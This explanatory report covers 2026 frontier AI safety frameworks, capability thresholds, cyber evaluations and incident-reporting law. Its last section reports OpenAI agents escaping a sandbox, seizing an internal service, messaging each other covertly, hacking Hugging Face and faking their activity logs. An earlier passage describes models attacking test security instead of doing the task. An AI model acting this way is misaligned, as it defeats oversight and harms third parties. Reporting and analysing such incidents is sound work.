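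Acting under uncertainty makes sense when a false alarm is cheap compared with a miss. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, H the harm that a safeguard would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm. The safeguard is worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the only adequate measure is a pause that costs $1 billion, the chance has to be above 20%. The same evidence may therefore justify classifiers while people still disagree about a pause. Anthropic later described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, which helps explain why it could act without being sure the model had crossed the threshold.

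A rule that applies unless the developer can show a model is safe also becomes less selective over time. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more capable models are available before they finish. Once developers can't show that their models are safe, nearly every new leading model needs the safeguards.

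Anthropic also changed one of the required safeguards in the month it released Opus 4. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but the change shows that a developer can make an if-then commitment easier to keep by weakening the required safeguards without changing the threshold.

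### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second is more ambitious and consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

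Version 3.0 also removed cyberattacks from the list of thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that version 2.2 had named sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but put off choosing a threshold and safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the category without choosing either. Anthropic still tests for these skills, but the policy doesn't require it to add safeguards, whatever the results. Meanwhile, cyberattack skill became the trigger for the American government's executive order of June 2026.

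| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards compulsory | Anthropic will keep ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| A model could automate sophisticated cyberattacks | Threshold and safeguards undecided | No threshold |
| A model could automate AI research | Thresholds at two levels, with required safeguards | One threshold, leading mainly to published goals, risk reports and some outside review |
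| Safeguards are not ready | No training or deployment | Firm commitment to delay only in two competitive situations |

#### Why Anthropic withdrew it

The main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

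Anthropic's argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, which is hard to know in advance. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. If one developer pauses and the others carry on as before, it falls to 3.9%. But if the pause leads the other four to take more risks, or deprives them of useful safety research, and each one's chance rises to 1.3%, the total is 5.1%, higher than if no one had paused.

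The argument against pausing alone also seems stronger for misuse than for loss of control. A person who wants help with a weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so a pause by one company achieves little if a similar model is available elsewhere. If the danger is that a model will escape its developer's control, pausing that model's development removes the danger it poses, whatever other companies do.

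Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was unsure whether its own models had crossed one, which weakened the case for others to act. The federal government had also shifted its focus toward competitiveness and economic growth. A single company might also not be able to provide the safeguards that the most capable models would need. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

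Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it withdrew the promise before its models reached those levels.

#### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their protection before it continues.

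Neither commitment applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic was worried about when it rewrote the policy. The commitment for a leading company may also matter less than it appears to, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

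#### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals, and publicly grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goals can motivate staff and let outsiders follow the work, but missing one doesn't stop a model's release.

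The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how people might misuse them and how well its safeguards work. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Some events require an extra analysis between reports. For example, Anthropic has 30 days to publish one if it finds that a model in internal use may pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Much of the policy has therefore moved from capability triggers to scheduled reviews, and now requires Anthropic to explain itself rather than stop.

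### Whether a promise that can be withdrawn is binding

Critics reply that a commitment is useful mainly when it is hard to keep, and that a company can't bind itself with a promise it may cancel. Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But outsiders who relied on the promise to pause could not enforce it, and Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had forced a long pause.

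*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a more favorable view of version 3.0. It concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also welcomes the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

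Honesty is a good reason for Anthropic to withdraw a promise it would have broken, but a weaker defence of the original policy, which the company had hoped would encourage others to adopt similar rules. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the idea influenced laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws may be the policy's most lasting effect, because a company cannot repeal them.

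California's SB 53 still lets a large frontier developer change its framework, even to weaken it, as long as it explains why, so the law binds a company only to the current version. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for such laws, so violating the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate SB 53.

### Later versions and the delay of November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and version 3.4, effective 8 July, appears to be the latest. One change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. None of the revisions restored the general promise to pause or added a cyber threshold.

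The threshold for automated AI research took the most work. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

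By November 2026 this was no longer a distant possibility. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. This doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy considers capabilities as a whole and compares the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research.

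Citing the Financial Times, the Swedish news site Techkoll reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). The threshold for automated research is a likely candidate, given METR's findings, but this is an inference.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, and had limited its own staff's use of one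 model.

Anthropic paused nine months after it had stopped promising to pause. This supports its claim that it would act cautiously without a binding commitment. A delay before training starts also gives more lead time than any trigger in the invented timeline. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no incident had triggered it. No published condition required the delay, and Anthropic alone will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

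The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. A pause long enough to develop safeguards against the most capable states would be a much harder test.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants lawmakers to slow AI development. One of his proposals would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too. This would apply an if-then commitment to every developer, largely solving the collective action problem within one country. He also suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

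In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that setting an example is enough. Amodei's strategy is for Anthropic to stay among the leaders and pull other companies toward better practices. Mowshowitz answers that this also pulls them into a faster race toward superintelligence, which is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's own practices are far from adequate.

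### How common capability triggers are

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025.

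| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When or how often to evaluate models | 9 |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

A complete if-then commitment needs all five, and METR's lists show that only six companies had them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since made its commitment to halt depend on its competitors, so only five companies still have complete commitments, if the others have not changed theirs.

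The thresholds also differ in wording. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much expected harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. Anterola and colleagues warn that companies may feel pressure to match the rival with the weakest trigger, and they propose common minimum thresholds.

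METR recorded whether each element was present. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the risk-management organisation SaferAI tried to measure how much the same twelve companies had committed to. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

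The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Area | Median | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
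| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. They also involve judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study. A low score partly reflects a comparison with industries that have had decades to develop their rules.

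The detailed results matter more for triggers than the totals. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, so a new kind of dangerous ability might not trigger any response. Several companies judged their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic adopted this approach more openly a few months later.

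Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. This vagueness weakens laws that rely on company frameworks. Under SB 53, for example, the state would struggle to prove that a company broke its framework by failing to consider a pause.

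## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds

Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds in February 2026 without deciding where the threshold should be. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, called High and Critical, and its models reached both within about seven months that year.

The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's equivalent of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks AI's biological and chemical skills, cyber skills, and ability to improve itself. Broadly, a model is High if it makes an existing danger much worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

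The cyber thresholds refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software through flaws its makers don't yet know about. A model reaches a level if it meets either of that level's two conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Condition A | Automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help |
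| Condition B | Automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for this level |

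The halt on Critical models ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Elsewhere, the framework requires those safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as after release. The 2025 text did not define a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Each new frontier model goes through automated tests before release, and OpenAI chooses in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, considers the results along with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the rating, and a board committee oversees it. This process lets OpenAI correct for a misleading test, but outsiders can't work out the rating from the scores alone.

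The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI has to announce the change, show that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2026 policy also takes competitors into account, but its commitments to delay don't set a similar minimum.

### From High to Critical

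OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The announcement doesn't name the model or give the evidence. The model was probably GPT-5.3 Codex, which Anterola and colleagues list as a February release. The word "treated" may mean OpenAI was acting as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. It also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, as High.

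According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for the next model, Astra. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, tightened protection of the model's weights, and set up monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and could interrupt risky actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

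This was narrower than the halt described in the framework. OpenAI could argue that the halt did not apply yet, because it had not determined that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it announced both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A company that controls both decisions can time them so that a compulsory halt never begins. OpenAI had at least acted on its suspicion before it was sure, and it had separately paused some training for two weeks after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

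#### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws, which it used in an attack.

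Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. But Condition A refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge how far these examples generalised.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, suggests that Astra's skills had limits. On tasks to find zero-day flaws in real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. These results leave some doubt about whether Astra was well past the Critical threshold or only close to it. Applying the stronger safeguards was probably right in either case, given how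 much damage a mistake could cause.

#### Safeguards and restricted access

OpenAI prepared for attacks by malicious users and for attacks that Astra might carry out without authorisation. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra doesn't refuse every forbidden request, OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for suspicious accounts.

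To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment. A model could cheat by attacking the security systems around the test instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning that it might be Critical. It published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day. The company says it delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks. It also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to admit more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. OpenAI expected these limits to prevent some legitimate defensive work too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

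The safeguard in the hypothetical timeline used to compare triggers takes five months to build, so 27 days would not have been enough. OpenAI could move faster because it had been improving its cyber safeguards since February. The High threshold therefore gave OpenAI about six months to prepare before a model might be Critical, which is the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended.

The next release came in November. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, as Critical in a safety document dated 17 November. The Sol line had gone from High to Critical in about four months. OpenAI again tightened its safeguards for risky cyber requests and added vetting for people who wanted fuller access, but it doesn't appear to have delayed the release.

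The Preparedness Framework has no cyber threshold above Critical, so an even more dangerous model would not trigger a new level of safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to prevent this. Under the text METR quotes, companies should define at least one risk level that their model has not yet reached.

### The UK's test of the Astra models

The most detailed outside evidence came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network to date. AISI had planted a way into an earlier network but not into Zero Energy, so the models had to find or invent one.

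The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate Windows systems for the company's offices, management and research. Each model started on an attacker's computer with network access but no login details. AISI told it only to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

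| Model | Release in 2026 | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a reliable skill, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of achieving them. At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts.

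Both Astra models did original security research during the test. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier networks. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly Condition B, which concerns new attacks on hardened targets by a model given only a general goal.

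The test conditions favoured the models in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice an attack and respond.
- A setup error let the models pose as computers inside the network and reach protected systems directly, without first breaking in from outside.
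- One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

AISI compares the starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. This makes the test weaker evidence about whether a model can break in than about what it can do once inside, though real attackers often get a foothold through stolen passwords. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A 15-hour run gives a security team plenty of time to notice something, and the test didn't measure whether either model would have avoided detection.

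Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack. Internet access was off, and the network was small and had no real users, who often make mistakes that attackers can exploit. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

### How often to test

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months later, on 3 September, and succeeded in every completed run. No model in between succeeded only some of the time.

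Ordinary progress can produce a jump like this because a long attack has many steps, and failing at any of them can end it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same chance q of completing each one. Its chance of completing them all is

P = q^32

If the model's chance of success at each step, q, rises from 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of completing the whole attack, P, rises from about 3% to about 72%. A pass-or-fail test of the whole attack would show the model going from almost always failing to usually succeeding, even though it had become only slightly better at each step. A threshold based on complete attacks can therefore give little warning.

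AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, shows how to get more warning. It has 32 steps, and AISI counts how many of them each model completes on average. Anterola and colleagues collect the results:

| Model | Release | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
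| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The number of complete attacks did not change between November and February, although the average number of steps completed rose by five. AISI first reported three successes in ten for Mythos Preview, and a later evaluation found six. The same model can therefore score differently on small samples, which is another reason to count steps.

Fixed intervals between tests have to be short to keep up with AI progress. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July and then waited six months, the interval in Anthropic's 2024 policy, would have missed both Astra models. Progress is fast even without sudden jumps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can handle, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7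 months. AISI's estimate in November 2025 was eight months. At the faster rate, task length would grow 2.4-fold in the six months between tests.

Testing during development is better than relying on fixed dates. OpenAI identified the danger in Astra in early August because it tested the model before it was finished. The Preparedness Framework requires tests before release, and earlier ones if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. After the events of 2026, a company should probably assume that every new leading model could pose such a risk and test at each major stage of training. It should also repeat the tests when better tools become available.

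The tests are also hard to keep up to date. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Once models always pass a test, only differences in time and cost can show which of them is more dangerous. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

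### A common threshold for different companies

Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold, which a model crosses if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". As with biological weapons, the additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would result. Anterola and colleagues consider Google DeepMind's threshold roughly equivalent to OpenAI's High threshold, but a model could reach High without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers were likely to use that model. Google DeepMind has no equivalent to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

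OpenAI's version is easier to test directly because experts can give a model a hardened target and observe the result. Google DeepMind's is closer to what lawmakers want to prevent, but applying it requires estimating how many attacks would happen and how much damage they would do.

Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 to compare such thresholds by converting them into expected harm. For each kind of attack, they calculate

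expected yearly harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between the results with and without it, added up over all kinds of attack.

Take an invented case of ransomware, in which criminals lock a small firm's files and demand payment. Without AI, they get into the network by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time. They then have a 50% chance of reaching the important computers and a 40% chance of locking the files before anyone stops them. All three steps have to work, so

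P = 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 4%

Suppose an AI model gives them another way in, through a software flaw, that works 25% of the time. They fail only if both methods fail, so their chance of getting in rises to 1 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 40%, and P doubles to 8%. The model also saves them time, which lets them make more attempts.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 10,000 | 15,000 |
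| Probability of success (P) | 4% | 8% |
| Harm per success (h) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $80 million | $240 million |

The model adds $160 million of expected harm a year if anyone can use it. Anterola and colleagues multiply this figure by an exposure factor to account for restricted access. If vetting users cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm would be $16 million a year. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the factor can be above 1, because people can remove its safeguards. The same model could therefore be acceptable for approved security firms but not for the public. OpenAI justified its restrictions on Astra this way.

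Under their proposed minimum threshold, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones at all, within a budget of 100 million tokens and a preset number of attempts. The budget matters because models complete more steps when they can use more tokens. This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. Higher thresholds would cover finding flaws independently and attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

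The rule applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, which is meant to guard against a lucky result. But with the method used to calculate the interval, a single success always meets this condition, so the number of attempts largely determines how strict the rule is. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 20.

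GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in the data to cross this minimum, in April 2026, two months after OpenAI first treated a model as High. A shared minimum can therefore take effect later than a careful company's own threshold. It would matter more for companies with weaker cyber thresholds or none, such as Anthropic.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain. They chose the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors themselves, as illustrations. They start from $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The results from The Last Ones come from a simulation and don't directly measure success against real companies.

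Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies about $67 billion of added harm a year if everyone had access. They trust the conclusion that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of added harm a year, but not the exact percentage, and they don't claim that any existing access programme cuts exposure that far. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a minimum.

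#### Measuring the pace of AI research

Automated AI research needs a different method, because it could worsen many dangers without leading to any particular kind of attack. Anterola and colleagues propose establishing the normal trend in AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks it. Suppose the best models' score on a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year. If it rises by 10 points in the six months after a developer starts using a new model for research, the rate of progress has doubled.

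This would put the companies' thresholds on one scale. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of progress. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The companies use different baselines, but OpenAI's threshold clearly requires a much greater acceleration.

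A rate-of-progress test would give little advance warning. OpenAI calls its own version a lagging indicator, because progress has to speed up before anyone can measure it. Outsiders may notice even later if a company keeps its best models to itself. Cyber tests can give a warning before any attack, but this test would detect faster research only after it had begun, so regulators would need to have their response ready.

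### When a company's own thresholds become law

California's SB 53 gives company thresholds legal force. The law, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers its thresholds for catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Companies choose their own thresholds, so setting stricter ones exposes a company to more legal risk.

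The Preparedness Framework is written for much larger harms. To comply with the law, OpenAI published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says in that document that it will assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. Each tier calls for particular safeguards.

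In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The group said OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing the risk tiers it had promised. OpenAI had published Astra's Critical cyber rating, but that rating is part of the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

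OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It also pointed to the safety findings it publishes with its models.

That reply is stronger on substance than on the framework's wording. OpenAI did publish tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions, which are relevant to loss of control, but a general account of safety testing doesn't give a tier for each category. Much may depend on whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and whether its framework commits it to publishing them. If California's attorney general took up the case and proved all three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

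A missing tier is easier to prove than a failure to "consider" a pause, because anyone can check the published documents for it. This gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. OpenAI could also remove the tiers from future versions, since SB 53 lets companies weaken their frameworks.

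## The 2026 Hugging Face hack as a test of incident reporting rules

Capability thresholds are meant to trigger safeguards before a model does damage, while incident triggers apply after something has gone wrong. Incident triggers had their first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had already required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" for more than six months, but the state concluded that the hack did not qualify as one.

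### What happened, and how people found out

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. It had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. To see their full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It kept the models in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they broke in and took them without having been told to attack another company.

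In a later technical report, OpenAI traces the problem back to May. The report refers to "agents", meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get around the internet block and fails |
| 26 May | Agents get internet access, and at about this time an OpenAI team notices some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the hacking tests but advise that the tests need not stop |
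| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
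| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that agents were passing messages to one another, or understand why it mattered.

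The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI says it has found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

Almost everything the public knows about the hack comes from what the two companies chose to release. OpenAI also contacted law enforcement and other authorities, according to a spokesperson cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Within three days of the first public account, calls for a fuller one were growing, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among those asking.

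OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the models had behaved. The investigators reported in late August that about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board, around 700 joined the attack, and some faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, so the review left out the company's earliest chance to prevent the hack.

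### Testing the hack against SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Does the hack fit? |
|---|---|
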